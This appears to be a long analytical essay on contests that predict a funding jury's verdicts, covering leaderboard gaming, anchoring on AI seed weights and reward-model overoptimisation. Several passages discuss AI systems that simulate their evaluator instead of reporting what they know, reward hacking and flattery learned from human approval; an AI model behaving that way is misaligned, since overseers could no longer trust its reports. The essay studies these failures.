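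John Maynard Keynes described a related problem in 1936, when he compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice of all the entrants. Each entrant therefore tries to guess what the others will guess, and relies little on their own taste. Distilled human judgement avoids most of this circularity because competitors have to predict only the jurors, who are separate from them and win nothing by guessing what others will say. Traders who plan to sell before the jury reports are closer to the entrants in Keynes's competition, since their profit depends on what other traders will pay.

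### Reporting the truth or simulating the judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the same problem for AI systems that know more than the people training them. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while the owners watch through a camera. The AI can predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show it still in place. To predict that image, the AI must in some sense have worked out that somebody will tamper with the camera. The owners want to train another component, the reporter, to tell them about the tampering.

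They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would do well on those. A direct translator finds what the AI's own model represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. The two give identical answers if people have labelled every training case correctly, so training does not favor either. But if people have made mistakes, the human simulator does better because it reproduces them.

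In a jury contest, a model may have learned from code that the wallet relies on the library. A direct translator would use this information and report ½, the considered verdict. A human simulator would predict the answer of a juror who has never heard of the library, and report 8.

When people make no mistakes, whether training produces a human simulator or a direct translator may depend on which is simpler or faster. The simulator needs a model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the AI's concepts and ours. If the AI thinks in roughly human terms, the dictionary is short and translation is easier to learn. If the AI's model of the world is very large and unlike ours, the dictionary can grow without any obvious limit while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so simulation becomes easier. Speed can favour translation, because a translator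 can reuse conclusions the AI has already reached, but this advantage disappears if imitating human reasoning about the training cases takes little computation. An AI that already predicts people well may also give the simulator most of what it needs. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which should help with both translation and simulation, because the models share many of our concepts and are good at predicting what people will say.

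Christiano and colleagues treat human mistakes as a lesser obstacle because they hope to make them very rare. They estimate that if a reporter needed only 10,000 examples to learn honest translation, training could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. Mistakes could be far more common in a jury contest, since exaggeration or fame might affect most of the verdicts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every "robustly capable" agent (roughly, one that does as well as possible on the evaluator's score) simulates the evaluation instead of answering honestly.

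One remedy Christiano and colleagues suggest is to penalise an answer only if people judge it unambiguously worse than an alternative. This would change the incentive in a jury contest too. In the example, jurors would see the reports 2 and 4 side by side, and the competitor who said 2 would lose nothing unless they were sure that 4 was better. Many jurors who spontaneously say 4 might be unwilling to make that judgement. But the rule would also stop distinguishing between competitors whose answers are close.

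### When a sense of merit is the cheapest predictor

This assumes that competitors know the jury's average verdict, but in practice they have to estimate it from a few hundred verdicts that often disagree. They may find it easier to judge which project actually contributed more and hope the jurors did the same.

The 2025 trial provides some evidence for this. Gasquez asked nine language models with web search to compare pairs of projects by their contributions to Ethereum. He turned the 612 comparisons into weights without using any of the jury's verdicts. These weights held first place on the public leaderboard for most of the contest, and adding the jury's comparisons didn't improve their score. His more conventional models, which tried to learn the jury's preferences from data such as GitHub stars and numbers of contributors, generalised poorly. Of the 321 different pairs in the training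 data, 252 had a verdict from only one juror.

The language models never saw the trial jury's verdicts, so they can't have learned its peculiarities from them. But they could still have some of the same biases, because they learn from what people write, and people write more about famous projects. Gasquez notes that fitting weights directly to the training verdicts, with no other information, would have placed in the top three. That ranking makes the direct fit look better than it is, because the public leaderboard scored it on the same comparisons it was fitted to.

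A competitor needs more data to correct for a small or narrow bias than for a large or broad one. An estimate of a bias from n verdicts is typically off by about s/√n, where s is the spread of the individual verdicts, so correcting for the bias improves the score only if the bias is larger than that. Suppose verdicts typically miss the average by a factor of five. Each project in the trial's training data appeared in about 17 comparisons, so a bias for or against one project would have to exceed a factor of about 1.5 to be worth learning. For a general tilt towards the better-known project in each pair, 8% would be enough, because all 407 comparisons can be used to estimate it. Sparse data therefore protects a contest far better from detailed, local biases than from broad ones such as fame and exaggeration, which competitors can also foresee without data.

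Research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model (the student) learns from the imperfect labels of a weaker one (the teacher) and sometimes becomes more accurate than its teacher, supports a more optimistic argument. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines whether differences in what the two models know can explain how a student with 60% accuracy learns from a teacher with 70% and reaches 75%. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse simple models mathematically and find several ways a student can surpass its teacher. For example, it can learn the easy features of a task from the teacher and use its own earlier training for features the teacher can't capture. Similarly, a model that knows more about cryptography than the jurors might learn from them what the question is about and then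 answer it better than they do.

Models trained this way would differ in which of the jury's errors they leave behind. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that a student model inherits only some of its supervisors' errors, so two equally accurate supervisors can differ greatly in how useful they are to it. A model has trouble reproducing errors that follow no pattern, but it can easily learn a preference for famous names. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students with weak teachers still do worse than models trained on correct labels.

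These studies also differ from a jury contest in that the researchers grade the student against the correct answers, so they can see when it has become more accurate than its teacher. Deep Funding grades models against more verdicts from the jury, so a model that was more accurate than the jury would incur the b² penalty on every comparison where the jurors share a bias. Its developer could avoid most of that penalty by making the weights steeper and favouring famous projects, and a few hundred public verdicts are enough to tune both adjustments.

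## Checking whether submitted models have learned the jurors' habits

To qualify for a prize, competitors in Deep Funding had to publish an account of how they tried to predict the jury. The 2026 contest had three parts. Competitors divided credit among 98 projects, estimated how much of each project's value came from its own work rather than its dependencies, and divided credit among the dependencies of 83 projects, which meant estimating 3,677 separate shares. The published accounts describe several ways to score well without learning what jurors value.

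### Starting from an AI's answer

The jurors in the third part were mostly the projects' own maintainers. Niemerg's app showed them a list of dependencies with seed weights, which were shares that an AI model had already filled in. The jurors' task was to change any weights they disagreed with. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, they corrected perhaps four to seven entries in lists of about 70.

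The seed weights were public. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a competitor called Anas describes treating them as the strongest prior because most jurors probably edit only a few values. Another competitor, who predicted only how far the jury would depart from the seed, trained decision trees on 45 features of each dependency. Feature importance measures how much each feature contributes to the model's fit. Features derived from the seed made up about 77% of the total, including 60% from a dependency's rank in the seed.

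The importance figures measure only what helped to predict where maintainers departed from the seed, so they don't mean that 77% of a verdict came from it. If maintainers tended to raise the top few entries and lower the rest, rank would predict the departures well, even though every change was a correction.

The size of the departures is a better guide. A submission's score in this part is the sum of the absolute differences between its shares and the jury's, averaged over the scored projects. The score runs from 0 to 2, and half of it is the proportion of credit the submission misplaces. Anas reports that the unaltered seed has a total error of 1.037 on the three projects with public jury answers, or about 0.35 per project, so the maintainers moved only about 17% of the credit.

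They may have left the rest alone because the seed was good, or because it was already on the screen. Suppose a maintainer would have given a dependency the share u if she had never seen the seed. The seed gives it s, and seeing s moves her a fraction a of the way towards it. Her recorded answer is

v = u + a(s − u)

and the gap between the seed and her answer is

s − v = (1 − a)(s − u)

The gap is small if she anchored heavily (a is near 1) or if the seed was close to her own view (s is near u), and the recorded answers determine only the product of the two terms. If the seed is 40% and she enters 44%, she may have wanted 44%, or she may have wanted 60% and moved four fifths of the way towards the seed. A competitor who predicts 44% is right in both cases.

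There is some evidence that the seed was good. Niemerg's system searched each project's code to see how it used each dependency, wrote a case for each one, and then compared them in pairs. Several maintainers said it had correctly picked out the three to five most critical dependencies in nearly every case. They formed that opinion with the list in front of them, so anchoring may have influenced it. But at least one maintainer argued for a larger share because of upcoming protocol work that the AI had no information about, which suggests that this maintainer read the list critically. A maintainer who moves towards the seed may also be learning from it, if it reminds her of something she had forgotten.

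The evidence for anchoring is that the maintainers seem to have entered few of the shares themselves. The organisers published 162 shares for the three projects. If the maintainers made four to seven corrections per list, they would have entered only 12 to 21 of these. The others would be seed values, perhaps rescaled so that each list still summed to 1. Between a fifth and two fifths of the shares in each list are below 0.0001, and a maintainer is unlikely to have chosen such a small number. A model that fits all 162 shares closely has therefore learned mostly from another model's output, although the maintainers may have read and accepted some of the values they left unchanged.

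AI output also reached the jurors in the first part of the contest. Next to each pair of projects, the app displayed an AI model's preferred project, a multiplier and a short explanation. Niemerg based these on weights that Gasquez had produced earlier, and instructed the language model writing them to disagree with those weights less than 10% of the time. A model that had been given each project's rank in the same weights also wrote the app's project summaries. If a competitor's model resembled Gasquez's, it could have scored well partly because the jurors had been reading his conclusions.

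*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that the winning model from the 2025 trial selected 80 of 201 candidate projects for the 2026 round, subject to some manual exclusions, and set the market's opening prices. Any habits the model had learned from the trial jury could therefore affect which projects the next jury saw.

### Good scores from published answers

About a week before the third part was due to close, the organisers published the jury's shares for Checkpointz, Prysm and Hardhat, the three projects scored on the public leaderboard. A competitor called Ash then built a model from 22 features, including the number of source files that import each dependency and the dependency's ratings from language models. The model scored 0.3600, where lower is better. Ash next asked language models to emulate the jurors and divide the credit directly, and the score fell to 0.0753.

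The improvement shows that a language model can repeat numbers it has been given, but not that it can work out what jurors will say. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the prompt for Prysm said that three named dependencies were equally important, at about 0.20 each, and that another deserved about 0.0002. The jury had given those same shares. Ash tried several language models and preferred one that returned 0.20 for each of the three over one that returned 0.154.

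Ash's engineering explanations for the numbers may still be correct. The dependency at 0.0002 is used once, when a user sets up a key, and never while the program is running. The earlier model had given it 7% because it looked like an important piece of cryptography with few alternatives. The maintainers seem to have known something that the features didn't capture. But Ash worked out the explanations after seeing the answers, and a determined person could probably have explained a biased answer just as well.

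Another competitor, who writes as bobs, pasted the published shares into three different submissions. All three scored a perfect 0.0000, so an organiser could not use the public score to choose between them. But they differed widely on the other 80 projects. The two furthest apart differed by a total of 96.4, so about 60% of the credit on a typical project would go to different dependencies.

The same thing happened in the first part of the contest after the organisers released jury weights for 50 of the 98 projects on 3 June 2026. One competitor had spent months reducing an error of 0.4297 to 0.2555. Copying the 50 published weights and giving almost no weight to the other 48 projects reduced the error to about 0.00000000005 and won first place. The write-up in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* concludes that "the best model is the jury itself". If the organisers had adopted this submission,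 nearly half the projects would have received almost no money.

Some competitors in the third part also tested their models by fitting them to two of the three public projects and predicting the other. The table shows their results converted to the contest's scale, with the seed for comparison.

| Model | Error per project on the public answers | Error on a project withheld from training |
|---|---|---|
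| Seed weights, unaltered | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Ash's 22-feature model | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Decision trees that correct the seed | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| bobs's decision trees, before pasting | 0.12 | 1.34 |

The models that fitted the published answers best did worst on a new project, and none of them beat the seed. But there are only three projects, and they differ greatly. The top dependency has 59% of the credit in Checkpointz and 20% in Prysm. Each project's own maintainers judged it, so withholding a project also withholds its jurors. The failures could therefore come from unfamiliar dependencies or from unfamiliar jurors.

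Ash's result also bears on the anchoring question, because the 22-feature model came about as close to the maintainers' answers as the seed did, apparently without using the seed weights. If it didn't use them, a good reading of the code can get that close without anchoring. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the model does, because Ash chose and adjusted the features after looking at the model's errors on all three projects.

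Verdicts that competitors haven't seen would be a fairer test, and the organisers held some back for the final ranking. A competitor who posted after the contest's first part closed on 19 June 2026 was still waiting for that ranking. The prediction market that runs alongside the contest settles only after GG25, the next round of the grants platform Gitcoin, ends. So all the scores quoted in the 2026 write-ups are provisional.

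### Language models that never saw a verdict

Gasquez's long lead on the 2025 public leaderboard, using nine language models and no jury data, is still the best evidence that a model can predict jurors without copying them. The jurors in that trial saw no AI recommendations, so his success can't be due to jurors and models having read the same suggested answer, whereas a similar success in 2026 could be.

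It shows that the jurors' verdicts had something in common with what the models knew or believed about the projects, which might be knowledge of what each project does or a shared preference for well-known names. Evidence from 2026 counts against the crudest form of the second explanation. Anas fitted a blend of public signals to the jury's shares, and the signals based on numbers of stars and copies on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, received negative weights. In the first part of the contest, Anas found that star counts overrated niche libraries and underrated Ethereum's specifications.

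The number of other projects that depend on a project didn't predict the verdicts either. Its correlation with the jury's weights was −0.13, too close to zero to mean much. Jurors gave the most credit to specifications and to the programs that run Ethereum nodes, and little other software depends on these directly. So they weren't simply rewarding popularity among programmers or a central place in the dependency network. They could still have favoured names that are famous within Ethereum, since a specification that every juror knows may have few stars.

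Leading the public leaderboard was weaker evidence than it sounds. One model ranked high without having seen any verdicts, and fitting weights to the public verdicts would also have earned a place in the top three. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, a team that joined five hours before the deadline describes reaching first place by fitting a standard model to the juror data, which by then included the public test answers. The team knew it had overfitted. Another competitor reached the provisional top ten with a neural network that treated the projects as a connected graph, but earned nothing on the final leaderboard.

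Gasquez's comparisons can't have been overfitted in this way. He later tried various adjustments and checked the leaderboard to see which helped, so this selection may have slightly improved his rank. He also reports that the unadjusted comparisons did quite well against the training verdicts, including when he withheld whole jurors.

Language models did less well at predicting the size of the differences in 2026. Ash found that they "often understood the story but missed the magnitude". Predictions from one prompt were badly wrong for Solidity and Prysm. A better prompt fixed some of the problems, but its predictions still missed how much credit the jury would give to the contract language Vyper and the security tool Aderyn. Some of this error may come more from how jurors used the scale than from misjudged projects, because even a model that judged merit perfectly would fail to predict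 inflated multipliers.

The second part of the contest shows how much a competitor can gain just by matching how the jurors used the scale. The organisers supplied starting estimates of each project's originality, from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.51. *Field Notebook*, a competitor's write-up, explains how to find the jury's average. The score was the average absolute error, so an entry of all zeros would score the average of the jury's answers, which was about 0.77. The competitor then raised the starting estimates to an average of 0.77 and narrowed their spread while keeping their order, and the error fell from about 0.2925 to 0.1382.

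This entry halved the error without any new information about a particular project. The competitor also had four AI raters re-rank the projects by the contest's own definition of originality, and gave the new ranking the same average. That version scored worse, at 0.1843. Another entrant in this part dropped an ensemble of language models because it raised the error however small its weight. The average of 0.77 may be a fair judgement of projects that are mostly substantial. It may also reflect the jurors' generosity, especially if they were rating projects close to their own. Learning that average improves a model's score by the same amount in either case.

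Competitors in an earlier contest couldn't copy published answers, because the answers didn't exist yet when they submitted their entries. In spring 2025, Gitcoin and the Ethereum Foundation offered $10,000 for predictions of how much money each project would receive in Gitcoin's next grant round. Gitcoin's *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that competitors had 36 hours between the end of applications and the start of the round. There were eleven valid entries, and Gasquez won with a root mean squared error of 0.016.

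The organisers hoped to use such models to spot manipulated results and to evaluate new projects in "shadow rounds". But the models had to predict what a grant round would pay out, and someone can forecast payouts well without agreeing with them. The organisers' forum post, also titled *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, lists conditions for repeating the exercise, including public results and a time lag after the list of eligible projects is fixed. A jury contest could meet these conditions by collecting the deciding verdicts after entries close.

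### Imitating jurors one at a time

A model might predict a jury by imitating each member separately. Niemerg tried this while building the recommendations for his app, using language models to simulate the ten most prolific jurors, and found the results "lackluster". The simulated jurors tended to choose option A when the options were in alphabetical order, and they defaulted to round multipliers such as 5 regardless of the underlying weights.

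These are habits of the simulation. In the 2025 data, Gasquez found that the side a project appeared on made a negligible difference overall, although a few jurors favoured one side. A model can therefore get a verdict wrong for reasons unrelated to the jurors' values or biases, and an organiser who looks only for human biases will miss those errors.

*LLMs as Simulated Jurors* found a similar mismatch when it reran a 2023 mock-jury experiment on sexual assault cases with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in place of the human jurors. The human jurors had barely reacted to how long the complainant waited before reporting the assault, but the models judged the defendant more likely to be guilty when the delay was short. A jury of these models would have introduced a bias that the human jurors didn't have.

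Ash noted that in the 2025 contest, simple models of the pooled comparisons generalised better than complicated systems fitted to individual jurors. The median juror made only 12 comparisons, which left little data for fitting individual jurors, so the result doesn't show that jurors lack stable dispositions.

Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues had better data in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026). They recruited 410 mock jurors and gave them a questionnaire about their background, experience and attitudes to issues like workplace discrimination and corporate responsibility. All the jurors then read the same summary of a wrongful-dismissal case and reached a verdict. The researchers trained two standard models on 273 jurors and tested them on the other 137. Three professional jury consultants predicted the same verdicts from the same questionnaires.

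| Predictor | Correct verdicts among 137 new jurors |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees voting) | 81.8% |
| Nearest neighbours (the verdicts of similar jurors) | 79.6% |
| Majority of three consultants | 69.3% |

The published precision and recall imply that about 57% of these jurors sided with the same party, so always guessing that verdict would have been right 57% of the time. Since all the jurors read the same case, the models beat that rate only by predicting differences between jurors, which required no understanding of the case or judgment about who deserved to win.

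This is an unusually clear case of the danger for a jury contest, but it is still hard to say whether the models learned biases. One juror may side with the worker because she believes that companies owe their workers a great deal, a value she would defend on reflection. Another may do so because of a grudge against a former employer. Their questionnaire answers can help predict both verdicts.

The organisers' reviewers disagreed about whether competitors should imitate jurors. Niemerg entered the 2025 contest with a system that had an AI persona for each juror. According to the feedback in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, one reviewer thought it could have been the best model if it worked perfectly, but called it "gaming the system". Another praised it as more likely to generalise than a model trained on a handful of verdicts. A reviewer criticised another entrant for trying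 to "do better" than the jurors when the purpose was to mimic them, a standard by which learning the jurors' shared biases counts as success.

### Withholding whole jurors

Organisers can find out more by changing which comparisons they hold back. The rules of the 2025 trial called for each juror's comparisons to be divided equally between the training data, the public test and the private test. The final ranking therefore tested models on new questions answered by jurors who also appeared in the training data. A model that had learned the peculiarities of the busiest jurors could benefit from them in that ranking. The five-hour team noticed that the division was unequal in practice. One juror had eight comparisons in the training data and two in the test, while another's were split about evenly.

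Researchers studying language datasets encountered this problem some years earlier. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied datasets in which a few paid workers had written most of the questions. Models did better when told who had written a question, and they could often recognise the most productive writers from the text. They also tended to do worse on questions by people who had written none of the training data. Geva and colleagues recommended having different people write the training and test questions.

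A jury contest can follow this advice by setting some jurors aside and publishing none of their verdicts. With about 40 jurors and 12 comparisons each, setting aside ten would provide about 120 verdicts. The organisers would then score every model on questions it hasn't seen, once against verdicts from jurors in the public data and once against verdicts from the jurors set aside. If a model's error is clearly larger for the jurors set aside, and the two sets of questions are equally hard, the model has probably learned something specific to the jurors in the public data. The comparison needs care because a single juror with extreme multipliers can move the averages a long way.

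Some suspicious results can be spotted without new jurors. In the trial, jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects deserved more. If every pair of projects splits the jury in the same proportions, about 72% of jurors must favour one project and 28% the other, because two jurors chosen at random would then disagree 2 × 0.72 × 0.28, or about 40%, of the time. A model that always picks the majority's favourite would match 72% of individual verdicts, or slightly fewer if some pairs are more divisive than others. No model that gives the same answer for every juror can be expected to beat 72%, so one that reaches 85% over many verdicts must have used information about the individual jurors or had access to their answers.

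The same calculation applies to funding panels. In *Silicon Reviewers*, Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj propose training AI agents on past evaluations to replicate expert panels, so that funders can test reforms in simulation. They note that a quarter of funding decisions would change with different reviewers. An agent that knew how reviewers behave in general, but nothing about a particular panel, could therefore match at most about 85% of that panel's decisions. If an agent matched more, that would be a reason to check what it had learned about those reviewers.

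Testing a model on new jurors won't reveal a bias that they share with the old ones. If both groups consist of Ethereum developers who have heard of the same projects, a model that favours famous names will do equally well on each. Recruiting the second group from a different population, such as people who use Ethereum but don't write software for it, makes the test more demanding. But then a larger error may only mean that the two groups value different things.

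### Changing a cue that shouldn't matter

A more direct way to find a bias is to change something irrelevant and see whether the predictions move. An organiser could swap the order of two projects, replace their names, or alter the seed weights that a model receives. The responses can be expressed on one scale. If the organiser doubles a dependency's seed weight relative to another's and the predicted ratio rises by a factor of 1.5, the model's sensitivity to the seed is

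log 1.5 / log 2 = 0.58

A sensitivity of 0 means the cue has no effect on the model's prediction, and 1 means the prediction follows the cue completely. The trees that corrected the seed would probably have high sensitivity, because they start from the seed and use its ranks to adjust it.

High sensitivity shows that a model relies on the seed, but the model may be right to do so if the seed summarises the code well. To tell whether the model is reproducing the jurors' anchoring, the organiser also needs to measure how far the jurors follow an altered seed, by randomising the starting values they see.

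Names are difficult to test because a language model can use a project's name to retrieve legitimate information about the project, so hiding the name removes that information along with any prejudice. An organiser can avoid this by inventing two projects, describing their code, users and dependencies in full, and giving one of them a famous company's name in half the trials. If the predicted ratio changes with the name while the description stays the same, the name itself is affecting the prediction. Real projects are less suitable because a model may recognise one from its description.

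None of this is possible if competitors submit only a finished list of weights, as they did in both contests, because a list can't respond to a new cue. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* suggests that future competitors submit working programs, mainly so that organisers can reuse them in later rounds. This would also let organisers run each model hundreds of times with different names, orders and starting values.

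### Scoring against quick and considered verdicts

The test closest to the question that matters compares a model's answers with what jurors say quickly and what they say after reflection. For each question in a small sample, let q be the logarithm of the jury's average quick ratio, c the logarithm of its average considered ratio, and x the logarithm of the model's ratio. Summed over the sample, a simple index of the model's position between the two is

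h = Σ (x − c)(q − c) / Σ (q − c)²

The value of h is 0 for a model that always gives the considered verdict and 1 for a model that always gives the quick one. In the example of the wallet and the cryptography library, the juror's quick ratio was 8 and her considered ratio was ½, four doublings apart. A model that answers 4 is three doublings from the considered verdict, so its h is 0.75. A model that answers 1 is one doubling away, so its h is 0.25.

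The index can separate models that the contest scores equally. Answers of 4 and 16 are both off by a factor of two from the quick verdict of 8, so they receive the same penalty, but h is 0.75 for the first and 1.25 for the second. The second model exaggerates the difference between the projects even more than the juror did, and an organiser who cares about considered verdicts should prefer the first.

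Questions where reflection doesn't change the jurors' verdicts add nothing to h, so the organisers should choose many where they expect it to, such as comparisons between a famous project and an obscure one. They also have to allow for noise, because a random error in the measured c shifts x − c and q − c in the same direction, which makes a good model look closer to the quick verdicts than it is. To remove this effect on average, they can split both the quick and the reflective jurors into two groups and use a different group's averages in each of the factors being multiplied.

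Unlike the test with altered cues, this one needs nothing from competitors except their weights. The organisers could therefore apply it to the lists submitted in 2025 and 2026, including the one that Gasquez's language models produced without jury data. They would first need carefully considered verdicts on a few dozen of the same pairs.

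## Selecting hard on a small jury sample: the comparison with reward models

The organisers of a jury contest compare many submissions with a few hundred verdicts and keep the ones that agree best. Developers of language models select in a similar way on a larger scale, and researchers have measured the effects of selecting too hard.

### The rise and fall of the true score

A developer who wants a language model to write answers people like can't ask people about every answer it produces in training. Instead, people compare some pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives every answer a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

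1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, this training will produce more of them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much harm this does. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with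 the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the reward model's scores are used to adjust the language model itself, making high-scoring answers more likely. To compare different amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the various answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold scores:

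best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the reward model. A larger a means faster improvement at first, and a larger b means an earlier decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, where the gold score is a²/4b, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and its gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The formula for this second curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The table follows the best-of-n curve for the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25.

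| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The score from the small reward model kept rising throughout, so a developer watching only that score would have seen steady progress.

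The average curve is much smoother than the results for a single question. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model choosing from 10 answers picked "A sponge". Choosing from 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the gold judge scored far lower. Choosing from 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold judge scored slightly higher than the sponge. The gold judge evidently had its own peculiarities, but the experiment treated its scores as the truth.

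Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline came later and the peak was higher. More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and training on 2,000 comparisons four times helped much less than training on 8,000 different ones. Making the language model larger had little effect on when the decline began. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warned that future models might deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs were too weak to do.

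### Later findings, and what human approval teaches

The experiment used language models from the GPT-3 series, but later work has found the same pattern with newer models and methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), results from ordinary best-of-n selection improve and then get worse as n grows, while results from a more cautious selection rule keep improving. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into physical actions. With more candidates, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high. Choosing randomly among the high-scoring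 candidates instead of always taking the top one helped modestly.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the gain over an average answer can't exceed

σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread in quality among answers, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling and risks exploiting errors. Because M appears inside a logarithm and a square root, the ceiling rises very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by less than 40%. Experiments with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters closely followed a curve of this shape over the same range, even when random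 noise had reversed a third of the labels. The curve was smooth from 600 comparisons upward, so the threshold of 2,000 in the earlier experiment may not apply generally.

Both experiments treat the gold judge as right by definition, so they can show what goes wrong when a reward model imitates its judge imperfectly, but not when the judge is mistaken. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Mistaken judgment is the more important problem for a jury contest, because jurors can be mistaken.

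Research on reward models trained to predict real preferences fills part of this gap. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that people comparing answers tend to choose the longer one, and that training on their choices turns a slight preference for length into a very large one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that reward models often give long answers high scores regardless of helpfulness, and can also favour exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that even state-of-the-art reward models respond to familiar phrasing, which can favour answers written in the style of particular language models.

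Training can introduce flattery in the same way. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of Gemma, a Google language model instructed to follow Anthropic's written principles for its own model, Claude. Those principles discourage flattery, but the fitted reward model gave it a positive weight. The judge was an AI, so the result applies to people only indirectly, but it shows that giving a judge clear instructions doesn't guarantee that its choices will follow them. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites a study in which training on warmly written conversations, without any preference judgements, made five models about 40% more likely to affirm users' mistaken beliefs. If people prefer a warm tone, training on their approval could therefore also increase flattery.

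Removing one such bias often doesn't solve the problem. Reward models that were trained to rely less on length predicted people's preferences less accurately, and failed more than twice as often on prompts where people had good reason, or at least a tendency, to prefer a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting a single bias pushes optimisation towards other biases correlated with it. A jury contest that corrected for a project's fame might likewise reward its age or the number of people discussing it. *From Constitutions to Control* made a reward model less sensitive to users' stated opinions by penalising flattery directly, but this worked because the researchers had already decided that flattery was bad.

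### From reward models to a contest

A jury contest can involve this kind of selection twice, first when the organisers choose among submissions, and later if the funded projects adapt to the submission that won.

| | Training a language model | Choosing a winner | Later funding rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Answers people would endorse | Weights jurors would endorse on reflection | Projects that deserve their funding |
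| Score that stands in for the goal | Reward model's score | Agreement with the sampled verdicts | Weight from the winning model |
| What gets optimised | Answers | Submissions | Projects |

The original design that Yeung and colleagues describe chooses the submission with the least error. This is best-of-n selection in which agreement with the sampled verdicts serves as the reward model.

Suppose 100 competitors enter, and the true quality of their submissions follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each measured score is the true quality plus an error that depends on which questions the jury answered and how its members felt that day. For now, assume this error is independent of quality and also has a standard deviation of 1. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

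The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's measured lead over the average submission is therefore about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5. To find how much of this lead is real, we can use a formula that Gao and colleagues apply to reward models:

expected true lead = measured lead × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

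Since the two variances are equal, half of the winner's lead in score reflects better quality, which makes the winner about 1.8 standard deviations better than the average submission. The truly best submission would be 2.5 standard deviations better than average. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of submissions.

| Submissions | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead | True lead of the best submission |
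|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The winner's measured lead is always larger than its true lead, but the true lead still grows with each additional submission. With 100 submissions, the winner is worse than average in only one contest in 101.

This reassurance doesn't depend on the bell curve. As long as error is independent of quality, a better submission has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one. If some errors are enormous, as they might be when one juror answers 999, luck may decide the contest almost entirely. The winner's expected quality then falls towards the average of all submissions, but it can't fall below that average.

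### When the winner is worse than average

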